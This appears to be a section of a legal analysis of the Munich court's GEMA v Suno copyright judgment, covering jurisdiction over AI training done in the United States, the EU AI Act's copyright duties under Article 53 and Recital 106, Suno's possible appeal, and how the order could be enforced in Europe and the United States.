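After the Munich judgment, SOCAN, GEMA's Canadian counterpart, also sued Suno in Canada's Federal Court. Boles reports that SOCAN filed the suit on 2 September 2026 and listed 150 outputs that it considers infringing.

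### Four claimants and one American company

Suppose an American company with no EU seat trains a generator in the United States on music and books. It then puts a copy of the model on a server in each claimant's country and offers the service to users there. The table shows in which home court each claimant could sue and which law that court would apply. It follows the Munich court's reading of Section 131(2), which a higher court could still reject.

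| Claimant | Training in the United States | Copy of the model on a local server | Service for local users |
|---|---|---|---|
| German collecting society | German court that can hear a German claim against the same company (Section 131(2) VGG); US law | German court at the place of infringement (Section 131(1) VGG); German law | Same court; German law |
| German record label | No German court, unless the company has property in Germany and the case has a sufficient link (Section 23 ZPO); US law | German court at the place of infringement (Section 32 ZPO); German law | Same court; German law |
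| French novelist | French court (Article 14 of the Civil Code); US law | French court; French law | French court; French law |
| Danish collecting society | Danish court only if the company has property in Denmark; probably US law | Danish court at the place of infringement; Danish law | Same court; Danish law |

All four could also sue the company over the training at its seat in the United States, under American law. Owners of American works must register them before suing there, but most foreign works are exempt. A foreign owner who has not registered in time still cannot claim statutory damages or lawyers' fees. But the claimant gets discovery, which GEMA could not get in Munich.

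The label owns recordings, not compositions, so whichever court it chose, its German claims would require it to show that the model contains or reproduces the actual sound. The training copies therefore matter more to the label than to GEMA, since the company copied the recordings themselves when it built its dataset. But the label may be unable to bring a claim over those copies in Germany.

The novelist has the easiest access to a court, but she has to check which rights she still owns. French authors often assign the right to reproduce their books to a publisher. If she has assigned that right worldwide, the publisher may be the one entitled to sue over the copies. A French publisher can also use Article 14. If she has sold only the English translation rights to an American publisher, she or her French publisher may still hold the American rights in the French text.

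The Danish society could also try to sue in Munich. Section 131, as LG München I quotes it, refers to claims by "a collecting society" and does not mention a German seat. However, the judges justified the special forum partly by the German rules that regulate such societies, which apply less fully to a society based in Copenhagen. But a 2014 EU directive requires every member state to regulate its collecting societies, and a rule that only German ones could use would raise the question of discrimination within the EU.

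Even then, the Danish society would need a German infringement of rights that it manages itself. Collecting societies usually represent each other's repertoire in their own countries through reciprocal agreements, so GEMA may hold the German rights in a Danish song. It would be simpler for the Danish society or its members to give GEMA the American rights as well, much as the composers of the six pieces did. Record labels and novelists might do something similar through German societies in their own fields, but those societies would need to manage the relevant rights as part of their business, not just act as claimant in a lawsuit.

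### Moving servers, restructuring and leaving a market

According to Reed Smith, training offshore is "no safe harbor" after the Munich judgment. How true that is depends on the claimant and the country. In Germany, an American company without local property faces little legal risk from a record label over its past training, but considerable risk from GEMA. In France, both pose a risk.

Moving the servers would affect only the claim about the stored copy. A collecting society could still use the German service as a basis for adding the training claim, and Article 14 does not depend on servers.

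AI companies could achieve more by restructuring, because Section 131(2) covers only claims against the same infringer. Suppose an American parent trains the model and never deals with European users, while an Irish subsidiary holds the European copies and runs the service. If only the subsidiary infringes copyright in Germany, a collecting society has no German claim against the parent to which it could add a claim about the training. It also could not use Section 131(2) against the subsidiary, because the subsidiary has its seat in the EU.

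This would work only if the two companies really acted separately. A parent that supplies the model, decides how it works and takes the profits may share responsibility for what happens in Germany, and a collecting society only has to allege this plausibly to establish jurisdiction. GEMA won its case against OpenAI in the same court, with an American company as one of the two defendants, even though OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary.

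Claimants from anywhere could also sue an Irish subsidiary in Dublin for everything it does in any country. Under *Hejduk*, they could sue it in other member states too, over the damage there. A company with no EU seat now would be exchanging the risk of a training claim in Munich for the risk of being sued in a court with power over its entire European business.

An AI company could keep GEMA's training claim out of the German courts only by never entering the German market, because leaving after it had infringed copyright there would be too late. A French novelist could still sue the company in Paris, even if it had stayed out of every European market and had no servers or users in France, but the novelist would have to win under American law.

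Developers can avoid disputes over which court has jurisdiction by training on music they have licensed. A week before the judgment, GEMA began offering a licensed dataset of about 178,000 sound files in more than 60 genres. Reed Smith says the dataset already has its first customer. Suno trained on millions of recordings, so a developer would need many more licences to build a comparable collection. Suno has agreements with Warner, BMG and Believe, according to Boles, but a licence from a music company covers only the rights that company holds.

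## The AI Act and models trained outside the EU

A European court that hears a claim over training in the United States has to decide it under American law. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, instead makes a copyright policy a condition for selling certain AI models in the EU. Lawyers disagree about whether that condition covers training abroad. If it does, the European Commission could fine a developer for ignoring European opt-outs even if the training was lawful where it took place.

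### A condition for selling in the EU

Article 53 of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 53(1)(c), a provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must identify and respect opt-outs from the text and data mining exception. Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

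Under Article 2(1)(a), the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It therefore covers a company in California that does so, but Article 53 leaves open whether the company's copyright policy must extend to copies it made in California.

The AI Act addresses this point in Recital 106, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. According to the European Commission's *Recital 106* page, providers should comply with the duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training takes place, so that nobody gains an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards. According to Freshfields, the passage came from negotiations between the EU institutions, in which legislators apparently wanted to prevent a "race to the bottom" in AI training.

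*Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) discusses an example from law professor Alexander Peukert. A company trains a model in Japan, where copyright law gives developers more freedom than EU law does, and then offers the model in the EU. A European rightsholder complains that the company ignored its opt-out. Under the country-of-protection rule, Japanese law governs the copying, so the company has probably not infringed copyright. Japanese law would still apply if a collecting society managed to bring the claim in Munich under Section 131(2) VGG. But if the policy required by the AI Act has to cover training abroad, the company has breached the Act anyway.

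### The dispute over Recital 106

Giuseppe Abbamonte, whom Quintais cites for the broad reading, treats Recital 106 as a requirement for entering the EU market. On this view, anyone who sells a model in the EU has to meet EU conditions, just as a foreign toy maker has to meet EU safety standards. Malte Stieper and Michael Denga go further, arguing that the EU copyright directives thereby "acquire direct effect" against private companies outside the EU. Rosati's *Infringing AI* (2024) stresses that the Act treats data mining as a step towards developing and offering a model. Quintais describes a related argument that EU law may govern copying done abroad because that copying is essential to a product sold in the EU.

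Quintais rejects the broad reading. He argues that recitals are not binding and cannot create duties, and that Article 53(1)(c) requires compliance only with EU copyright law, which does not apply to copying outside the EU. Bristows' *Training AI models and extraterritorial application of copyright rules* similarly objects that the recital appears to add a requirement missing from the article. The Lisbon Council, a think tank, published Quintais's paper with support from Meta and Google, though he states that he did the research independently.

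Whether training outside the EU infringes EU copyright is a separate question from whether it breaches the AI Act. On copyright, Quintais has the better argument. Copying works for training and offering the finished model are different acts, and the Munich court judged them under different laws. Stieper and Denga accept that offering a model in the EU does not sufficiently link the earlier copying abroad to the EU. Their claim about direct effect is also hard to reconcile with settled EU case law, under which a directive cannot by itself impose duties on private parties.

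The broad reading of the AI Act is stronger than Quintais allows. The duty to have a copyright policy is in a binding article, and courts may use a recital to interpret an article that leaves a question open. If the policy had to cover only copying inside the EU, a developer could avoid the rule on opt-outs by training in Virginia, which is what the legislators wanted to prevent. Quintais comes close to conceding the point when he writes in his summary that violating Recital 106 would breach the AI Act and lead to administrative penalties.

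The EU has attached conditions of this kind to sales before. It bans the sale of cosmetics tested on animals, and in 2016 the EU Court of Justice held that the ban can apply to tests done abroad if the company uses the results to show that the product is safe for the EU market. The relevant article did not mention where the tests took place, and the court reasoned that companies could evade the ban by testing abroad if it covered only tests done in the EU. Unlike that article, Article 53(1)(c) refers to a body of law with its own territorial limits, EU copyright law.

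The EU Court has not yet decided how far Article 53(1)(c) extends. *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence* (Milejska, 2026) concludes that the EU's global ambitions conflict with territorial copyright, which creates legal uncertainty for developers outside the EU.

As a compromise, some scholars have proposed that the duty cover foreign developers only if they scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU. Quintais doubts that this would work, because websites often keep copies on servers in many countries and nobody may know which server supplied a file. In Suno's case, for example, knowing that the songs came from YouTube does not reveal which server sent each recording.

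Even the broad reading leaves a gap, because Article 53 covers only model providers. Bristows gives the example of LAION, which compiles datasets that others use to train models such as Stable Diffusion. Such a dataset maker could copy works abroad without any duty under Article 53. The developer that trains on the dataset would have a duty, but it is unclear how thoroughly it must check what its supplier did.

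### Suno's defence under the AI Act

In Munich, Suno used the Act as a defence to the claims under German law. It argued that Article 53(1)(c) determines the scope of the text and data mining exception, and that a provider that publishes the summary of its training content has done everything copyright law requires. According to Suno, the duties in Article 53 make sense only if companies may sell models in the EU without licences for all the works they use.

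LG München I rejected this defence. The judges held that Article 53(1)(c) refers to the exception but does not define its scope, and they cited Recital 108, under which the Act does not affect the enforcement of copyright. They also relied on Recital 107, under which the summary is meant to help copyright owners and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights. Under Suno's interpretation, publishing a summary would instead have left the owners with no rights to enforce.

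Suno also pointed out that the Commission's template for the summary has a section on data scraped from the internet. The judges replied that listing such data does not make it lawful to use. They also did not accept that following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models was enough, because its copyright chapter states that adherence "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright".

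Suno was right that the Act assumes some unlicensed training is lawful, because a duty to respect opt-outs would be pointless if developers needed a licence for every work. But this shows only that developers may sometimes copy works whose owners have not opted out. The judges had already held that the exception does not cover keeping recognisable songs in a finished model.

The judges also noted that Article 53 began to apply only after the infringement. That alone would not have been enough, because GEMA also wanted an injunction against future storage. The judges were therefore right to address the substance of the defence.

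A provider that breaches Article 53 does not automatically infringe copyright. But Quintais warns that a court might treat failure to follow a recognised opt-out standard as failure to respect the opt-out itself. The provider could then lose the protection of the exception, at least for copies it made in the EU.

### Whether Suno's model is covered

The judges rejected the defence without examining whether Suno's music generator is a general-purpose AI model. If it is not, Article 53 does not apply to Suno, and the company was relying on compliance with duties it did not have.

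The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as presumptively general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train it and it can generate language, images from text or video from text. Developers typically need about that much computing power to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data.

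The guidelines include an example very close to Suno. In it, a developer uses 10²⁴ operations to train a model specifically to generate music from text prompts, including lyrics. The model meets the initial test because singing lyrics counts as generating speech. But the Commission says it is not a general-purpose model if generating music is all it can do competently.

On this approach, Article 53 probably does not cover the versions of Suno's generator at issue in Munich. Recital 106 would then not help GEMA against Suno, even on the broadest reading. It could matter much more for the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can handle many kinds of tasks.

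The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court can interpret the Act authoritatively. Rightsholders could point to Recital 99, which describes large generative models as typical general-purpose models and mentions audio among their outputs. But the Commission enforces the rules and says it will base enforcement on the guidelines, so it is unlikely to use Article 53 against a model that only generates music.

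### The code of practice and enforcement

The code of practice is voluntary. Providers can use it to show that they comply with Article 53, or they can show this by other adequate means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The copyright chapter asks signatories to:

- adopt and implement a copyright policy
- copy only lawfully accessible content when they crawl the web, without circumventing technical protection measures
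- respect opt-outs in robots.txt files and other machine-readable forms
- take measures to prevent outputs that unlawfully reproduce training content
- give rightsholders a contact point for complaints

Suno's conduct would have conflicted with the rule on technical protection measures, because it bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher. When Quintais analysed the third draft of the code, it was unclear whether such commitments extended to crawling outside the EU. Earlier drafts had mentioned Recital 106 or suggested that signatories would voluntarily apply the rules abroad, but the third draft did neither. Quintais thought one could read it as a promise to make reasonable efforts everywhere, or as one limited to copying that EU law already covers.

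The Commission's power to fine providers under Article 53 began on 2 August 2026, two days after the Munich judgment. It can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

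Rightsholders cannot enforce these duties in court. Quintais writes that individuals can only complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Composers would receive none of the money from a fine.

The training summary may help rightsholders more, as evidence for a copyright claim. A summary that named Like Company's websites would have been useful to it, because it had little to show that Google had trained on its articles. But under the template, providers list the main sources of their data, not every work. A summary that mentioned only YouTube would not have shown GEMA whether Suno had copied "Forever Young".

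### Proposals in 2026

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament called for EU copyright law to apply to all generative AI on the EU market, "regardless of the place of training", according to CEPIC's *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU’s creative sector* (2026). The resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. It also called for fair payment for the use of protected works. According to its official summary, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, Parliament considers current copyright law insufficient to deal with licensing for generative AI.

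The composers' alliance ECSA (2026) welcomed the vote and asked the European Commission to take Parliament's recommendations into account. The resolution does not change the law, because Parliament cannot legislate without a proposal from the Commission. The Commission welcomed the resolution in its reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), but that does not commit it to proposing the change.

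Parliament's position goes further than Recital 106. Under the broad reading of the recital, the Commission could penalise a provider whose policy did not cover training abroad. If EU copyright law itself applied, rightsholders could also sue for infringement, and fair use would be no defence.

Other countries could object that the EU was regulating conduct on their territory. The EU could reduce this conflict by regulating the sale instead. For example, it could prohibit companies from offering a model in the EU if training it there would have infringed copyright. British law already uses a similar hypothetical test for imported infringing copies, and Getty relies on that rule in its appeal.

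Such a law would also make it easier to find a court with jurisdiction, because the infringing act would be offering the model in the EU. A German record label could therefore sue at home without relying on Section 131(2) VGG. But developers that had complied with their own country's law when training their models, like the company in Peukert's example, would have to obtain licences for works whose owners had opted out, retrain their models without those works or stay out of the EU market.

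## The appeal and the enforcement of the order against a US company

New EU legislation would take years. Until then, GEMA has to rely on a judgment against a company that may keep very little money in Europe. The judgment was also open to appeal when the court issued it.

### The position in December 2026

Suno said after the ruling that it was evaluating "all available options, including an appeal". In its statement, quoted in iMusician's *End of Year Deadlines for Digital Music Distribution 2026*, Suno objected that the court had mischaracterised how its technology works, how people use it and how American law applies. Neither Suno nor GEMA appears to have announced since then whether Suno appealed.

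Suno had one month to appeal, counted from the day the court served the full judgment on Suno's lawyers. According to PPC Land, an English translation of all 143 pages was circulating by 3 August, so the period probably ended in early September. If Suno did not appeal in time, the judgment became final and GEMA gained the right to print the operative part in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. GEMA would very likely have announced that, so its silence suggests that Suno did appeal, but does not prove it.

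GEMA also does not appear to have announced that it has posted security, asked for a fine or granted Suno a licence.

Suno has changed its models, though probably not because of the Munich court. It launched v6 worldwide on 9 September and planned to retire all earlier models the same day (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music*, 2026). *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno had already agreed in its November 2025 settlement with Warner to retire the earlier models. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said the company had trained v6 from scratch on different data, including data licensed from Warner, BMG and Believe. Suno has also capped monthly downloads and promised to watermark and fingerprint its audio.

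Retiring versions 3.5 and 4 does not end the dispute. The order refers to those two versions, but German courts apply an injunction to any later conduct that is the same in its essential features. The injunction would therefore still apply if v6 also contained "Forever Young", but GEMA would need new evidence because its six outputs came from the old models.

In their second American lawsuit, the record companies say that Suno built v6 by knowledge distillation, which means training a new model to reproduce what an older one has learned. The songs could have survived in v6 that way. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*, adds that Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, had described v6 as building on the outputs and user data of earlier versions. According to Music Business Worldwide, Suno says the user data only shows which of two generated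 versions a user preferred and does not include audio that users uploaded. That leaves open whether Suno trained v6 on songs its older models had generated.

If Suno trained v6 on generated songs, GEMA would be in a stronger position than the labels, because it can sue over soundalikes. Training v6 on a copy of a generated song that follows the melody of "Forever Young" would involve copying GEMA's composition again, even if the dataset contained no original recording. GEMA would still have to show that such songs were in the training data.

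### What an appeal could change

The Munich Higher Regional Court would review the legal reasoning in full but reopen the facts only where it saw concrete reasons to doubt them. Suno would therefore probably focus on the refusal to appoint experts, which affected both the findings about the model and the account of American law. Suno could also challenge the jurisdiction over the training claim, because a 1965 decision of the Federal Court of Justice allows such a challenge on appeal.

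The Higher Regional Court could be the last German court to decide whether Suno's training was fair use. In a further appeal, the Federal Court of Justice checks only whether the lower court investigated foreign law properly, and does not itself decide what that law says. It could still review the disputes over Section 131(2) VGG and memorisation.

### Fines and seizures in Germany

While an appeal is pending, GEMA can choose which of the four prohibitions to enforce, because each has its own security of 150,000 euros. Enforcing all four would require 600,000 euros in security, which is also the value the court put on the dispute when it calculated the cost of the warning letter.

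The security protects Suno if a higher court overturns the judgment. GEMA would then have to compensate Suno for the losses that enforcement had caused, even if GEMA had done nothing wrong, and its liability could exceed the security of 150,000 euros. GEMA therefore has a reason to be careful about enforcing the ban on training. If Suno stopped developing a model in the United States because GEMA had enforced that ban, and then won on appeal, its loss could be many times the security. Enforcing the ban on storing the songs in Germany would be much less risky.

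To have Suno fined, GEMA would have to apply to LG München I and prove a culpable breach. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2008 that a court cannot fine a defendant for a breach that happened before the claimant had posted the security and formally notified the defendant. If GEMA has not done both, Suno cannot be fined for any breach so far.

The maximum fine is 250,000 euros for each breach, and a court may treat months of continuous service as a single breach. The money goes to the German state, not to GEMA. Any detention would apply to Suno's executives, who could avoid it by staying out of Germany.

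These sums are small for Suno. In June, at a valuation of 5.4 billion dollars, it raised 400 million, according to Tech Times' *Suno Raises $400 Million At A $5.4 Billion Valuation* (2026). Ten maximum fines would cost it less than 1 per cent of that amount. Schwarzkopp calculates that Universal and Sony could in theory win up to nine billion dollars in their second suit, at 150,000 dollars for each of more than 60,000 recordings.

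A different procedure applies to the duty to give GEMA information. If Suno refused, the court could impose payments of up to 25,000 euros at a time until it complied. GEMA cannot yet enforce the ruling on damages, which only declares that Suno is liable. Until GEMA has a figure for its damages and obtains a further judgment or a settlement, it can collect only its legal costs, including those of the warning letter.

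### What Suno has within reach

Suno has no known office in Germany, so the most obvious asset for GEMA to seize is money from German subscribers. GEMA could seize little from subscribers who have paid in advance, but a payment company or app store may collect their money and pass it on to Suno later. Under German law, a court can order the intermediary to pay the creditor instead. Apple and Google run their European app stores largely through Irish companies, so whether a company in Europe owes Suno anything would depend on Suno's contracts.

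GEMA could also pursue Suno's assets in other EU countries, because Brussels I bis makes a German judgment enforceable throughout the EU, even against an American defendant. The same applies to German fines. In *Realchemie v Bayer* (C-406/09, 2011), a Düsseldorf court had fined the Dutch company Realchemie for ignoring a patent injunction obtained by Bayer. The fine was payable to the German state, but the EU Court of Justice held that it could be enforceable in the Netherlands under the EU rules because its purpose was to protect Bayer's private right.

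The hosting contracts matter more for stopping the conduct than for raising money. The order binds only Suno, not the company that runs the edge servers or the app stores that distribute Suno's app. GEMA could still send them the judgment, and a host that then failed to act could lose its protection under the Digital Services Act. EU law also requires member states to allow injunctions against intermediaries whose services others use to infringe copyright. If a host or app store refused to act, GEMA would need to bring a new case against it and show that the current model still infringes. Losing its place in the German app stores could cost Suno more than a fine.

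### Taking a damages award to the United States

If Suno's assets in Europe were not enough, GEMA would have to ask an American court to recognise the judgment, and no treaty would help it do so. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which the EU has joined, excludes intellectual property, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

State law mostly governs whether American courts recognize a foreign judgment. Many states have adopted one of two model statutes on foreign money judgments, and Massachusetts, where Suno is based, has long had a version of the older one, from 1962. Under that statute, a judgment for a sum of money is generally enforceable if it is final and enforceable in the country that issued it. An appeal abroad does not rule out recognition, but the American court can wait for the result.

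Both model statutes exclude fines and other penalties, so an American court could not use them to collect German fines. In *de Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), however, the Ninth Circuit allowed the owner of rights in photographs of Picasso's works to seek enforcement of a two-million-euro French award imposed on an American publisher for breaching a court order. The court did not treat the award as a fine, partly because the money went to the rightsholder. German fines go to the state, so GEMA could not use the same argument.

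GEMA would have the best prospects of enforcing a damages award for the acts in Germany, because Suno did not dispute the Munich court's jurisdiction over those acts and defended itself on the merits. An award for the training would be harder to enforce, because an American court would check whether the German court had jurisdiction over Suno by American standards of fairness. Those standards normally require a claim to arise from or relate to the defendant's contacts with the place where the court sits. The Munich court's reading of Section 131(2) would not satisfy them, so GEMA would need to stress that Suno trained the model in the United States and then offered it in Germany. GEMA could also argue that Suno accepted the court's jurisdiction by contesting the training claim on the merits, but Suno had objected to jurisdiction over that claim.

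### *Viewfinder* and fair use as public policy

An American court can also refuse recognition if the claim behind a judgment is repugnant to public policy. The leading copyright case is *Sarl Louis Feraud v. Viewfinder*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2007. Viewfinder, a New York company, published photographs of fashion shows on its website. The French fashion houses Louis Féraud and Pierre Balmain sued in Paris, and Viewfinder did not respond. In 2001 the French court ordered it to remove the photographs and pay each house 500,000 francs, plus a penalty for each day of delay.

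A federal trial judge in New York refused to enforce the judgment because he thought it conflicted with the constitutional right to free speech. The Second Circuit set his decision aside as too hasty. It held that a court must first ask how far American law would protect the disputed use, especially through fair use, and then whether the foreign law offered comparable protection. A court could not refuse enforcement merely because French law protected dress designs and American copyright did not. The Second Circuit sent the case back because it did not know enough about the photographs to decide whether publishing them was fair use.

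GEMA would start from a stronger position on the training claim than the fashion houses did, because the Munich judges applied American fair use law. Under the second step of *Viewfinder*, the protection is about as comparable as it can be, because the statute is the same. Suno would have to argue that the judges applied the statute wrongly, but the American court does not retry the case, so a legal error is normally no reason to refuse recognition.

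But American judges may be less willing to defer when a foreign court applies US law. A Massachusetts judge knows little about French copyright and has good reason to leave it to a court in Paris, but decides fair use cases and may see mistakes in the Munich court's analysis, such as requiring Suno to show why it needed these six songs in particular.

Timing may also matter, because GEMA is unlikely to have a damages award much before June 2027, the deadline for the motions that could decide fair use in the record companies' first case. By the time an American court considered the award, judges in Massachusetts might have ruled on whether Suno's training was fair use. If they had found that it was, Suno could argue that enforcement would punish it in the US for conduct that is lawful there. GEMA would reply that the record companies' case concerned recordings, not compositions. If the record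 companies had won, Suno would have little basis left for a public policy objection.

For the German acts, Suno could make the more conventional objection that German law has no general fair use defence. Under *Viewfinder*, this matters only if American law would have protected the use, which Suno would struggle to show for a commercial service that returned the melody of "Atemlos". In a second *de Fontbrune* ruling, in 2022, the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar objection because it seriously doubted that copying the Picasso photographs was fair use. Suno's objection is also weaker because Viewfinder published its photographs from New York, whereas these claims concern what Suno did in Germany.

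### The ban on training in the United States

The model statutes cover only money judgments, so GEMA could enforce the ban on training in America only if a court there agreed to out of comity. American courts rarely enforce foreign injunctions, because they would have to supervise the defendant and punish breaches as contempt under an order they had no part in drafting.

Suno could itself ask a US court to declare the Munich order unenforceable in the United States. Google did this after the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order in 2017 requiring it to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide, in a case brought by Datalink's competitor Equustek. A federal court in California ruled for Google, but the Canadian courts left the order in force. Google relied on an American statute that protects internet services from liability for other people's content, whereas Suno would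 have to rely mainly on fair use.

LG München I acknowledged in paragraph 129 that enforcement is tied to territory. If Suno broke the ban by copying "Rasputin" in Massachusetts to train a new model, the court could still fine it and collect the money from assets in Germany, without any German official acting in the United States. The ban's effect would depend on what assets Suno had in Europe.

GEMA would also have difficulty proving a breach, because it cannot see what Suno copies in its own data centres. Under 28 U.S.C. 1782, however, a US federal court can order a person in its district to produce documents or testimony for use in a foreign court. GEMA could ask the federal court in Massachusetts for Suno's training records and use them in Munich to prove a breach and calculate damages. The American judge would have discretion to refuse, and might do so if the request seemed intended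 to avoid German limits on collecting evidence.

If stopping the training were GEMA's main aim, it would do better to sue in Massachusetts under American law. It could not wait for every German appeal to finish, because American law allows only three years to sue. GEMA says that Suno admitted training on its works before the Munich lawsuit began in January 2025. Even if the three years started only when GEMA learned of the copying, its claims over those copies would expire by January 2028.

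The American part of the order is mainly symbolic as a ban, because Suno had finished the training at issue before the judgment, GEMA risks a large liability if it enforces the ban too early, and American courts are unlikely to enforce it. Kai Welp, GEMA's general counsel, asked European lawmakers for help against companies that move to countries with weak copyright protection, which suggests that GEMA does not expect the courts to be enough.

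The ruling on damages is more useful to GEMA because it covers the American training copies as well as the acts in Germany. GEMA can claim money for both in one court and collect it anywhere in the EU, though the sum for four songs may be small. The judgment legally binds only GEMA and Suno, and other German courts can disagree with it, although Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026) quotes GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, calling it "a verdict of global significance".

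The pressure on Suno comes mostly from the further claims GEMA could bring. Suno trained on millions of recordings, and GEMA can sue over other songs for which it holds the rights, in a court that has already accepted its main arguments. Each new claim would need its own evidence, and a higher court could still reject the basis for the American part of the ruling. But Suno has already paid to settle with other rightsholders, and if it wants to keep its German customers, a licence may cost less than defending the same case for one song after another.
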